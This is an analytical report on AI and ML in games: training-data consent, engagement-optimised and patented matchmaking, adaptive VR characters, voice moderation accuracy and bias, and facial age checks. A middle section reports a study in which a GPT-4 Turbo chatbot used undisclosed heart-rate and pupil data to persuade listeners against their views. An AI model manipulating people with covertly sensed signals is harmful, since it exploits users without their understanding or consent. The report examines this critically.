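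Being able to withdraw helps players most before training starts. A player who learned about the drone partnership in June 2026 could stop scanning, but the model had already been trained on the old scans. Niantic Spatial could have asked players for permission before offering the model for a new kind of use. To honour a refusal, it would have had to retrain the model without that player's scans or keep a separate version for customers such as Vantor. Either would be expensive, so companies have good reason to settle the permitted uses before they train.

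Even a generous opt-out applies only to the company that offers it. Players who turn off Medal's setting may have posted the same clips on other sites, where researchers can find them. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained the game-playing model in *NitroGen* on 40,000 hours of publicly available video from more than 1,000 games. Their software automatically worked out the players' actions from the videos, so they did not need labels from a service like Medal or an agreement with the players.

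## Matchmaking and adaptive characters, models that choose what a player meets

Medal's clips and the *Pokémon Go* scans trained models for use outside the game. Other models learn from players and then determine whom those same players compete against or how a computer-controlled character talks to them. Players see the result but usually cannot tell how the software produced it.

Matchmaking is the most common example. When someone starts an online match, software picks opponents, and often teammates, from the people waiting to play. It usually looks for a good connection, a short wait and players of similar skill.

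### Pairing players so that fewer quit

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed engagement-optimised matchmaking, which instead chooses the pairings after which the fewest people are likely to stop playing. Most of the team worked at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

The idea rests on how players react to streaks. In one popular EA game, 5.1 per cent of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped playing for a week, compared with about 2.7 per cent of those who had lost two and then won. Among players who had won two, 3.7 per cent stopped after a third win and 4.9 per cent after a loss. At these rates, a hundred matches that each pair a player on two losses with a player on two wins would lead to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6 departures if the player on two losses always won, and 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8 if that player always lost. A company that wants to keep its players therefore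 has a reason to help the one on the losing streak.

Let s<sub>i</sub> stand for what the system knows about player *i*, including skill and recent results, and let c(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>) be the chance that *i* stops playing after meeting *j*. The system chooses the set of pairs with the smallest value of

Σ [c(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>) + c(s<sub>j</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>)],

added up over every pair. To estimate each term, Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent affects a player's decision only through the result. If *o* is the result for *i*, and *o′* is the same result seen by *j*, then

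c(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>) + c(s<sub>j</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>) ≈ Σ Pr(*o*) × [c(s<sub>i</sub>, *o*) + c(s<sub>j</sub>, *o′*)],

added up over win, loss and draw. Skill ratings supply the probability of each result, and a model trained on past behaviour supplies the chance of quitting after it. The assumption makes the calculation much easier, but it treats a narrow defeat and a humiliating one as the same.

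Take four players. Ana and Ben are experts on losing streaks, and each has a 10 per cent chance of quitting after a win and 55 per cent after a loss. Cara and Dev are beginners who take defeat calmly, with a 10 per cent chance of quitting after a win and 15 per cent after a loss. If each plays someone of equal skill, everybody wins half the time (ignoring draws). Each expert then has a 32.5 per cent chance of quitting and each beginner 12.5 per cent, so the expected number of departures is

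0.325 + 0.325 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.9.

Now suppose each expert plays a beginner and wins 75 per cent of the time. An expert's chance of quitting falls to 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.2125, and a beginner's rises to 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.1375. The expected number of departures is

2 × (0.2125 + 0.1375) = 0.7.

The system chooses the uneven matches. Cara and Dev now win a quarter of their matches instead of half because they are less likely to leave when they lose. A player could get better treatment from such a system by appearing likely to quit.

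### A small gain in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. Their model predicted whether a player would start another match within eight hours, using the player's last ten results and how often they had played recently. The researchers filled waiting pools with simulated players, paired them in four ways and repeated each test 10,000 times. The table shows the average number who kept playing.

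| Players in the pool | Similar skill | Random | Engagement-optimised | Designed to lose players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| 200 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.2 | 103.4 |
| 300 | 156.1 | 156.1 | 157.5 | 154.6 |
| 400 | 207.4 | 207.1 | 209.4 | 206.7 |
| 500 | 259.2 | 259.7 | 261.2 | 258.2 |

The researchers report an average gain of 0.7 per cent over skill matching. That average leaves out the smallest pool, where skill matching did better. Including it would cut the gain to about 0.3 per cent. In the pool of 500, even the method designed to drive people away lost only three more players than the best one. The simulated players quit according to the same model the system used to choose their matches, so the test could not show whether the model was wrong about real people.

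Chen and colleagues calculate that a 0.7 per cent gain in retention would compound to 15 per cent over 20 rounds. But only about 52 per cent of the simulated players stayed after each round. If that rate held for 20 rounds, about two players in a million would remain, and a 15 per cent increase in that number would be negligible.

The paper's best-known line is that skill matching is "actually worst among all matchmaking schemes". The A.V. Club's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* quotes it without its conditions. The claim holds only if quitting depends only on the result, and if a drawn match drives away more people than a match with a winner and a loser. It also assumes that players of equal skill draw more often, but in EA's own data about 20 per cent of matches were draws whatever the difference in skill.

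Newer research predicts larger gains. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) describes a model that plans sequences of matches and accounts for how players react to recent wins and losses. Applied to 5.4 million chess matches from Lichess, the model predicted 4 to 6 per cent higher engagement than skill matching, but Lichess did not pair real players this way.

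### What companies have patented and what they do

Chen and colleagues note that a company could replace the goal of keeping players with another, such as spending. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, had already applied for a patent on using matchmaking to encourage purchases in 2015, and received it in October 2017. PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking* quotes the patent's example of matching a junior player with an expert so that the junior player wants to buy the expert's items. According to Rock Paper Shotgun, the system might also place players who had bought a weapon in matches where it worked especially well.

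*Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) reports Activision's statement that a research team working separately from its game studios had filed the patent, and that no game used it. A patent shows that somebody wanted to own an idea, but it is not evidence that players have encountered it.

Published research is only slightly better evidence that a company uses a system. Many *Marvel Rivals* players suspect that the game uses engagement-optimised matchmaking, partly because employees of its publisher, NetEase, have written papers on similar systems. The developers deny it. No one has shown that EA or NetEase runs such a system in a live game.

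Companies do confirm some other uses of behaviour. According to GamesRadar, Embark Studios head Patrick Söderlund said that the shooter *Arc Raiders* matches players first by skill and then by how prone they are to fight other players. PC Gamer reports that some players liked the idea of matching peaceful players together, while others felt penalised for enjoying combat. However, FRVR quotes Embark's design lead as saying that the system only shifts the odds and that the game does not use skill-based matchmaking at all. Players therefore cannot tell from the company's interviews whether skill counts.

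Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CHAMP*, describe a system already running in a large team game, which they do not name. The game first gathers ten players with similar ratings. A neural network then predicts which side would win under different arrangements of teams and positions, and the system scores each arrangement as

fairness = 1 − 2 × |predicted chance of winning − 0.5|.

A predicted chance of 50 per cent scores 1, and 60 per cent scores 0.8. The system picks the highest-scoring arrangement that gives players acceptable positions. In live tests, it reduced the share of matches in which one team was far ahead on kills after five minutes. The reduction reached 20.7 per cent among the lowest-ranked players.

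This system uses behavioural data to make matches more even, and its predecessor, described in *CUPID (2024)*, also led more people to play again. So a company may not have to choose between fairness and engagement. But the network learns from a player's recent matches in every mode of the game. A player who tries a new character in a casual match may not expect the result to affect where the system puts them in a competitive match.

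### Activision's experiments on skill

In early 2024 Activision ran a test on half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*, in which the system still matched players by skill but allowed wider differences. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) reports the results after a month. Compared with the other half of the population, fewer players in the bottom 90 per cent by skill returned within 14 days, but more in the top 10 per cent did.

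Other measures mostly moved the same way. Players in the bottom 80 per cent quit more matches, and the top 10 per cent quit fewer. One-sided matches became more common for everyone. The weakest 20 to 30 per cent got fewer kills per minute, the top 10 per cent got more, and the rest saw no significant change.

Activision also tested tighter skill matching in the same game. This time 90 per cent of players quit fewer matches and the weaker ones performed better, but the strongest players had a worse experience. The company did not adopt the change, saying it wanted a balance.

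These tests are much stronger evidence than a simulation, because Activision changed the matchmaking of real players and compared them with a group it left alone. They show that looser matching benefits the best players at the expense of most others. In a comparison of two *Call of Duty* games, the weakest tenth of players finished in the bottom half of a match close to 90 per cent of the time under loose matching and about 75 per cent under tighter matching. The tests cannot determine whether either rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much weight the company should give to beginners' claim to a decent chance against skilled players' claim to easy wins.

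The tests also measured fairness only across skill levels, so they do not show whether disabled players, children or people who spend nothing get worse matches than others of the same ability. Activision's list of matchmaking factors includes connection, waiting time, skill, platform and voice chat but not spending, and outsiders cannot check the list. Activision's warning that the player population would "erode rapidly" without skill matching is a prediction, because no test removed skill completely.

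Activision ran the 2024 experiment without informing players, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). Telling players which group they were in could have spoiled the results, but the company could, with little trouble, have announced that it was running matchmaking tests and published the dates afterwards.

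Players who disliked skill matching could not avoid it by choosing a different mode. Activision (2024) said that weaker players would probably avoid a playlist without it, leaving only experts. In 2025, however, Activision made "minimal skill consideration" the default in *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, PC Gamer reports. The earlier findings on who benefits from skill matching suggest that this change would hurt beginners, unless the new game's design or players differ in some important way.

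### A speaker that copies its listener

An adaptive character responds to the person in front of it. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005), the best-known virtual reality experiment on this, used a very simple rule. A virtual speaker argued for a campus security policy while copying each listener's head movements with a four-second delay.

In one experiment, 69 students wearing VR headsets listened to a 195-second speech by a virtual speaker. The speaker copied the movements of half the students, and for the other half it repeated the previous participant's movements. Eight people noticed the copying, and the researchers left them out of the analysis (Jarrett, 2005, *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*). The remaining students rated the speaker as more persuasive and likeable when it copied them. The students it copied also tended to keep it in view, whereas the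 others sometimes looked away (*When computers mimic us, we love what we hear*, 2005).

The speaker used only the listener's head movements, which every headset has to measure. It needed no personality profile or understanding of the listener. However, leaving out the eight people who noticed the copying may have made the result look stronger than it was, because only people the speaker copied could notice it, and those who did might have reacted badly.

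Later results are mixed. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) had people describe photographs to avatars that copied their head and upper-body movements after one or three seconds. In their first study, 50 people felt slightly more rapport with avatars that copied them, but no more trust, and the statistical evidence was weak. At a one-second delay, 11 of 36 people noticed the copying, compared with one of 26 at three seconds.

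Hale and Hamilton then registered their methods in advance and tried again with 40 people. The study had a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one. They found no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on whether participants followed an avatar's advice in a maze.

The way a character copies someone may matter. *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect* found that copying helped when the character moved like a reflection, turning to its right when the person turned left. When the character turned to its own left instead, people reacted less favourably than they did to a character that did not copy them. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent*, copying improved the answers to only one of three questions about comfort. The studies suggest that mimicry sometimes makes people like a character more, but they do not show that it reliably changes minds.

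Bailenson and Yee predicted that characters which copy people might become common in games and chat rooms. Their warning about what designers could do was reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how many have done it.

### A chatbot that can read the wearer's body

Large language models allow a character to change its argument as well as its movements. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot became more persuasive when it received the listener's heart rate and pupil size from a VR headset. Each of 24 people had four conversations of six to eight minutes in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. The chatbot used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and had a voice but no body.

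In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to judge the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In the other two, it received neither. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation. Before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it.

Across all four conversations, people also moved their opinions towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. These counts leave out three conversations that began from a neutral opinion. Sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, but the margin of error runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

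The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. The chatbot asked fewer questions with sensing on, and a more assertive style might have been enough to persuade people. The instructions to adapt could also have made the difference without the measurements. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of adaptation in 251 of 252 cases when the chatbot had both the instructions and the measurements, and in 38 of 252 when it had only the instructions. That suggests the measurements changed what the chatbot said, but the persuasion test did not separate their effect from that of the instructions. Giving the chatbot somebody else's heart rate would have been a better comparison.

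After participants learned of the sensing, the advantage it gave the chatbot in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear drop in how far their opinions moved. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, tiredness or practice could explain the change in ratings. A warning gives people little to resist if they still can't tell how their signals are being used. One participant knew that the chatbot was using body signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

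Evidence from other settings is less dramatic. *The Bots of Persuasion (2026)*, an online experiment with 360 people, found that a chatbot's personality did not directly change how much they gave to charity, although it did affect their emotions and their view of the chatbot. *What Can I Do for You (2026)* tested an AI companion in a VR puzzle game and found that players valued staying in control more than getting extra help. No experiment here tested a commercial game character that sells things to players over weeks or months. Such characters may well prove highly persuasive, particularly as models have improved greatly since GPT-4 Turbo, but the evidence for that prediction so far comes from short conversations.

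### When personalisation becomes manipulation

Players often welcome games that adapt to them. A companion character that offers a hint after ten failed attempts helps the player do what they are already trying to do, and few players would object if they learned how it worked. But a system that detects frustration could also use it to time an offer to sell the player a better weapon. If it had inferred which players were impulsive, it could save the offer for those who find it hardest to refuse.

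A useful test is whether the method would still work if the player understood it. A hint easily passes, but the patent's idea of placing buyers in matches that suit their new weapon fails. Players treat match results as evidence of what the weapon can do, and a player who knew the company was controlling that evidence would discount it.

Engagement-optimised matchmaking is harder to judge. Ana may be glad of a win after a bad run and may not care much how she got it. But Cara is losing so that Ana will keep playing, and neither has agreed to this. EA's researchers measured whether people started another match, which is a poor measure of whether they were glad they did. Someone who stops after three defeats at midnight may be making a sensible decision.

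The strongest argument for considering engagement in matchmaking is that no matchmaking rule is neutral. Random pairing makes the game miserable for beginners, and skill matching denies experts easy wins. A game that loses all its players also benefits nobody. This justifies choosing a rule with engagement in mind, but not hiding that goal or making particular players lose more often because they are unlikely to complain.

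### What players could be told

A game company could disclose the goal of its matchmaking, the kinds of data it uses, and whether spending or the predicted risk of quitting plays any part, without publishing the exact formula. Players already try to lower their skill ratings on purpose to get easier opponents, and Activision describes changing its measure of skill so that they could not do this by killing their own characters. The goal and the list of inputs would reveal much less to cheats than the formula would, while still telling ordinary players what they most need to know.

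Wei and colleagues propose that characters that respond to measurements of a player's body should display a visible sign whenever they have access to this data and clearly indicate when it shapes a reply. They also want players to be able to turn the feature off, removing both the measurements and the instructions for using them, without losing the rest of the service. If only the sensor were turned off, the character would still try to guess the player's mood from what they say and exploit it.

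The EU's disclosure rules for recommender systems probably do not cover matchmaking. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The Act defines recommender systems as those that suggest or prioritise information in the platform's interface. Roblox's list of suggested games fits that definition well, but a matchmaker that silently assigns ten people to a match does not suggest information to them. A conventional shooter also may not count as an online platform, because the Act reserves that term for services that store and publicly distribute information users provide.

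A virtual world that shows users a ranked list of rooms, chosen partly by who is in them, would come much closer to meeting the definition than one that puts them straight into a room. The wording therefore seems to let a company avoid explaining itself by giving people less choice, which is an odd result. Bans on manipulation and the rules on personal data could still apply to either design.

### How an outsider could test it

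Players have tried to audit matchmaking themselves. After *Black Ops 7* reduced the role of skill, the YouTuber XclusiveReloaded played ten matches on an established account and ten on a new one. According to GamesRadar, connection delays were around 20 milliseconds in one match on the established account and eight on the new one. The difference suggested that the game was still passing over nearby opponents to find skilled ones. Knight reports in *Treyarch Responds to Claims There is Still SBMM in Call of Duty* that the developer, Treyarch, responded with its own explanation.

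A gap of one in ten against eight in ten is unlikely to be pure luck, but the two accounts may have played at different times or met different numbers of people online. Smaller effects need far more matches. Suppose an auditor suspects that buying a decorative costume raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor needs about

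7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 1,560 matches

with the costume and as many without it. At ten minutes a match, that is 520 hours of play. A losing streak proves nothing by itself either. Even in perfectly even matches, about 3 per cent of players will lose five in a row.

An auditor with access to the company's systems could do much better. They could take a record of everyone waiting at a given moment, run the matchmaker, then change one player's spending history or predicted risk of quitting and run it again. If the pairings changed, that information affected them. The auditor could repeat this across millions of past matches without anyone playing a new one, and check whether the same kinds of players repeatedly got worse matches.

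The same approach would work for a character. The auditor could replay one conversation with calm, stressed and randomly shuffled body signals and compare the replies, provided the company had kept the log that Wei and colleagues recommend. To find out whether the differences affect people, the auditor would need volunteers. *AI Watchdog (2026)* offers a model, although it tested ordinary AI conversations. The researchers planted manipulative turns at fixed points in tasks such as planning a trip, and followed each with a measurable choice. They also included neutral choices so that participants would not learn to expect a trick. In a virtual world, the auditor could have a shopkeeper character steer some volunteers towards an item and stay neutral with others, then compare how many in each group buy it.

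## Voice moderation and age checks as automated judgements

A mistake by a moderation model or an age check can take away a player's voice chat or account, and the player usually needs the company's help to undo it. An unfair match is easier to recover from because the player can start another one. Two of the best-documented moderation systems are ToxMod, which screens voice chat in *Call of Duty*, and Roblox's voice classifier, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, Roblox has required users everywhere to pass an age check before chatting.

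### From the microphone to a penalty

In August 2023, Activision began using ToxMod, voice moderation software made by the Boston start-up Modulate, in *Call of Duty*. According to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, the software first screens conversations as they happen for speech that may break the game's code of conduct. It then analyses suspicious conversations more closely, using tone, slang and the other players' replies to distinguish abuse from competitive banter, and sends likely violations to Activision's moderators.

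According to *Hearing the Problem*, a New York University teaching case (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), the first screening looks for signs such as shouting, crying, a player who goes unusually quiet, and an unfamiliar adult who draws a child into a one-to-one conversation. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, says ToxMod does not record and transcribe every word. The system still has to process the speech of everyone it monitors, even though moderators receive only a small part of it. Modulate says it does not identify speakers or create voiceprints.

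In Call of Duty, ToxMod reports players for what they say in voice chat, and Activision chooses the penalty. GamesRadar's *Call of Duty now uses AI to find and ban jerks* quotes an official FAQ as saying that ToxMod "only submits reports", sorted by type and severity. In Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025), Activision counts over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties in about a year, for voice, text and usernames together, but does not say what share a person reviewed. The penalties come to about 23,000 a day. If each review took one minute, just under 50 people working eight-hour shifts could review them all.

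Roblox automates more of the process, as its *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains. Software filters out silence and background noise, and a model scores the speech in segments of up to 15 seconds. The current version gives separate scores for eight kinds of violation, including harassment, sexual content and asking for personal information. A second model then chooses the consequence, which starts with a warning and becomes more severe if the behaviour continues. Roblox's moderators handle abuse reports from users, but the company does not describe any human check before these automatic penalties.

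When Roblox started building its voice moderation model, it had almost no labelled speech to train on, so it cut recordings at the pauses, transcribed each piece with speech-recognition software, and ran the text through its existing chat filter. The filter's results became the labels, and the model learned to predict them from sound alone, which is much faster than transcribing everything. If the software transcribes an accent incorrectly, or the filter is too strict about a dialect, the model learns from a wrong label.

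### Published accuracy

Roblox measures its voice safety model by recall, the share of abusive clips it catches, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless clips. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports that, at that setting, the first version caught 30.9 per cent of abusive English clips and the second caught 59.1 per cent. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) reports that the third version, which covers 30 languages, catches 61 per cent of abuse when the languages are weighted by use. The third version's training data included 250,000 hours labelled by machine and 29,000 labelled by people.

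The results behind that average vary widely by language. In the test results that Roblox published with the model, recall was 75.2 per cent in Polish and 67.9 per cent in English, but only 30.2 per cent in Arabic, 29.7 in Greek and 29.5 in Czech. The false positive rate is the same in every language, so the inequality is in how well users are protected from abuse. The model misses about seven in ten abusive clips in Czech and three in ten in English.

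Roblox also gives precision, the share of flags that are correct, which was 94.9 per cent in Polish and 68.5 per cent in English. This does not mean that the model treats Polish speakers more fairly. If *p* is the share of test clips that are abusive, then

precision = (recall × *p*) ÷ (recall × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)).

Solving for *p* gives about 20 per cent for Polish and 3 per cent for English, so the Polish test contained far more abuse. Abuse is probably even rarer in ordinary chat, so a larger share of flags there would be wrong. Roblox warned of this in 2024 and said it was using conservative thresholds for its live warnings.

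Activision's progress reports give neither recall nor a false positive rate for ToxMod, but a study of Activision's data puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) analysed 207 million records from late 2023, each covering one player in one match. ToxMod had flagged 0.037 per cent of them, or about 77,000. Even if every flag had been a mistake, ToxMod would have wrongly flagged only about four in every 10,000 records. But the study treated ToxMod's flags as correct, so it cannot show how many were right or how much abuse ToxMod missed.

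Activision's voice moderation also covers fewer languages than Roblox's. In November 2025 it worked in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and German, with Italian about to follow. (The 20 languages in Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) are for text.)

### Measured effects on abuse

The companies that make or use these systems produced all the main figures on whether they reduce abuse.

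| System and period | Reported change | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| ToxMod, North American trial, 2023 | Exposure to abuse down 50%, or 25–33% | Modulate and Activision |
| ToxMod, *Modern Warfare III*, after November 2023 | Exposure down 25%, or about 50% | Modulate and Activision |
| *Call of Duty*, January to October 2024 | Exposure to abusive voice chat down 43% | Activision |
| *Call of Duty*, December 2024 to November 2025 | Repeat offences of all kinds down 43% in *Black Ops 6* and 38% in *Warzone* | Activision |
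| Roblox, first rollout, reported in 2024 | Reports of severe voice abuse down 15.3%; violations per minute down 11.4% | Roblox |
| Roblox, United States, after the first launch | Abuse reports per hour of speech down over 50% | Roblox |

The first two rows have two figures because accounts differ. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* gives 50 per cent for the North American trial and 25 per cent for the later worldwide launch. Olaizola Rosenblat gives roughly the reverse in one passage, but 50 per cent for the trial in another.

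The trial had a good design, comparing players with and without active moderation, but it relied on ToxMod to measure exposure to abuse. If players learned to insult each other in ways ToxMod doesn't recognise, measured exposure would fall while the abuse continued. Roblox's figures on abuse reports avoid this problem because the reports come from users. However, Roblox does not describe a comparison group for the 50 per cent fall, and other changes to the platform could have contributed.

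The evidence on penalties is stronger. *In Suspense About Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two field experiments on Roblox with about 774,000 users in total. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, the first compared suspensions of an hour and a day for first violations, and the second compared one day and three days for second violations. Longer suspensions worked better. All three researchers worked for Roblox, and the experiments were not specific to voice. The result gives platforms a reason to lengthen suspensions, which would do more harm to users who are falsely accused.

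### When one group's harmless speech gets flagged more often

Suppose a model listens to 100,000 harmless clips from each of two groups, and its false positive rate is 1 per cent for one group and 2 per cent for the other. It wrongly flags

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 clips from the first group and

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 from the second.

A published average can hide this. If the second group produces a tenth of the clips, the overall rate will still be 1 per cent as long as the rate for everyone else is about 0.9 per cent.

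Escalating penalties widen the gap. Suppose three flags in an evening lead to a suspension and each player says 100 harmless things. If the errors are independent, about 8 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second will be suspended, so doubling the error rate here quadruples the rate of unjust suspensions. These figures are hypothetical, and a cautious company would set the threshold higher, but the same effect occurs at lower error rates.

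Research on text suggests that dialect could produce such a gap. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the labelling, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Roblox's voice model learned mostly from a text filter's verdicts, so it could have acquired a similar bias, but this is only a hypothesis.

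Roblox breaks down its published results by language, but not by accent, dialect or disability. Activision's progress reports contain no such breakdown either. Disabled players could plausibly suffer more errors. Someone who is hard of hearing may speak loudly, and someone with Tourette syndrome may swear involuntarily. Roblox's model also has a category for "disruptive audio", which could affect people with vocal tics or noisy breathing equipment, but Roblox left that category out of its evaluation.

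Outsiders could test part of this because they can download the model. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, they would need about 2,300 harmless clips from each group, or just under ten hours of speech per group at 15 seconds a clip. The clips would need to come from many speakers, since one person's clips tend to produce similar errors. The version that Roblox runs internally may also behave differently from the downloadable one.

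### Estimating age from a face

Roblox began requiring age checks for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December 2025 and extended the rule worldwide in January 2026, as Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) announced. Users can show identity documents or let software from Persona estimate their age from images of their face. Roblox says the images are deleted immediately after processing. The check puts each user in one of six age groups, which Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* lists as under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or over. By default, users can chat with people in their own and adjacent groups, with further limits for the youngest.

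The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, found that the estimates for under-18s were wrong by 1.4 years on average. This error is impressively low for an estimate from a face, but large relative to age groups that span only two to four years. If errors follow a bell curve and Roblox uses the estimate unadjusted, a child of fourteen and a half, in the middle of the 13–15 group, has about a 40 per cent chance of being put in the wrong group. The real errors may be distributed differently. The share of users put in the wrong group would be more informative than the average error, but Roblox does not publish it.

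If the software mistakenly places a 14-year-old in the 9–12 group, the child loses voice chat. But if it places the same child in the 16–17 group, the child can chat with young adults, which the check is meant to prevent.

In January 2026, Destructoid found Roblox's help forum on Reddit full of complaints that the age check had got users' ages wrong, although it classified Destructoid's reporter correctly. The complaints show that errors happen but not how often, because users who were classified correctly have little reason to post.

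At launch, Roblox said that users could appeal by showing identity documents and that parents could correct a child's age through parental controls. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) then added one chance for adults to redo the check and one for parents to correct a child's age. These routes may not always work. The French child-protection association e-Enfance describes a mother whose son the system had classed as an adult. The error bypassed the parental controls she would have needed to correct his age, and she found no way to reverse or appeal it.

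Errors in age checks also have greater consequences than before. In June 2026 Roblox introduced separate accounts for younger users. According to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*, children aged five to eight cannot chat and can play only games with the mildest content, those aged nine to fifteen can play somewhat more, and most restrictions end at 16. S&P Global reports that people who decline the check cannot communicate and are limited to the content for the youngest group. Roblox describes the checks as "entirely optional", a description that was more accurate when they controlled only chat.

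### Questioning an age because of how someone plays

Facial age estimation uses images from one occasion, and the user knows it is happening. But Roblox's rechecks based on patterns of play depend on continuous monitoring. Roblox announced these rechecks in January and by February described the system as working.

A face check cannot detect an adult who uses a child's account after the child has passed the check. Monitoring behaviour can help, and Roblox told Ofcom that it uses behaviour partly because people share accounts and devices. But a nine-year-old's account could also be flagged because an older brother sometimes borrows the tablet, even if nobody is trying to deceive Roblox.

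Roblox's announcements name only patterns of play as examples of these behavioural signals and give no accuracy figure for them. The 1.4-year figure applies only to faces. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the system flags disabled children more often than others.

Wrongly prompting a child to repeat the age check is a fairly mild penalty, since the child can retake it and keep their age group. It is worse for a child whose face the software misjudges, because the second check may well repeat the error. Roblox could reduce this risk by offering another method whenever a child's play suggests a different age from the face check.

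### Protecting players by monitoring them

The case for monitoring is strong because the abuse is common. Olaizola Rosenblat cites a 2023 survey across five countries in which 51 per cent of multiplayer gamers had encountered statements inciting discrimination or violence in the past year. Modulate says that player reports addressed only a small fraction of the violations ToxMod found. Doing nothing also harms the victims' privacy and freedom. When Pappas first offered game studios voice-changing software, the studios asked if it could make every female player sound male.

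Roblox uses AI to look for grooming of children in text and voice. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports Roblox's claim that its early-warning system identified nearly 70 per cent of the potential child endangerment cases the company detected in the year to August 2026. The figure excludes cases that nobody detected, and their number is unknown. Roblox told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of its age checks, so there is not yet good evidence of how much they reduce grooming.

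Automated voice moderation monitors the speech of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Players can turn voice chat off, but this puts them at a disadvantage in a fast team game.

Morrier and colleagues tested a method that monitors fewer people by deciding before each match whose voice to monitor. It predicts the chance of abuse from eight facts, including the player's skill, whether friends are on the team, and how many reports others have recently filed against the player. It monitors someone if the prediction, plus a bonus for uncertainty, exceeds the cost of listening. By monitoring 30 per cent of the player records, the method caught 72 per cent of those that ToxMod had flagged. A method based on each player's own past offences caught 48 per cent.

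Most players would gain privacy, but the burden of monitoring would fall on players the model rates as high-risk. Playing with friends and reporting other players both raise the predicted risk. A player who reports abuse could therefore be more likely to be monitored, which seems unfair. A company could leave reporting out of the model and accept slightly worse predictions.

### What a player needs in order to appeal

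To contest a penalty, a player needs to know what they supposedly said, when they said it, and which rule it broke. The label "harassment" alone doesn't identify the remark if the player talked all evening. The company should let the player hear the clip, which means keeping it until the time for appeals has passed. Deleting all audio immediately would be better for privacy but would leave no recording to review.

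The reviewer must be able to overturn the result and should hear the conversation around the clip, because friends who insult each other for fun can sound abusive in a 15-second clip. Many games offer appeals, according to *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026), but their codes explain how to report a player more clearly than how moderation works internally.

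Individual appeals will not reveal a bias against a dialect, because each player sees only their own case. To reveal it, companies need to publish error rates for different groups, along with the share of appeals that succeed. That share cannot replace error rates, because many people, especially children, will never appeal.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act makes several of these protections compulsory. Article 14 requires online services to explain their moderation rules and tools, including automated decisions and human review. Services mainly for children must give this explanation in language children can understand. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give specific reasons when it restricts someone for breaking the law or its terms. It must also disclose whether it used automation to detect the violation or make the decision.

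Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, though its decision is not binding. Article 15 requires yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, but no platform has to break them down by accent or disability.

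Roblox publishes reports under the Act. Whether the Act covers *Call of Duty* is less certain, for the reason given in the discussion of matchmaking, and live speech that a service transmits without storing may fall outside some of these duties. Articles 17 and 20 are also poorly suited to age errors, because they deal with restrictions imposed for something a user posted or said, and a child placed in the wrong age group has usually broken no rule.

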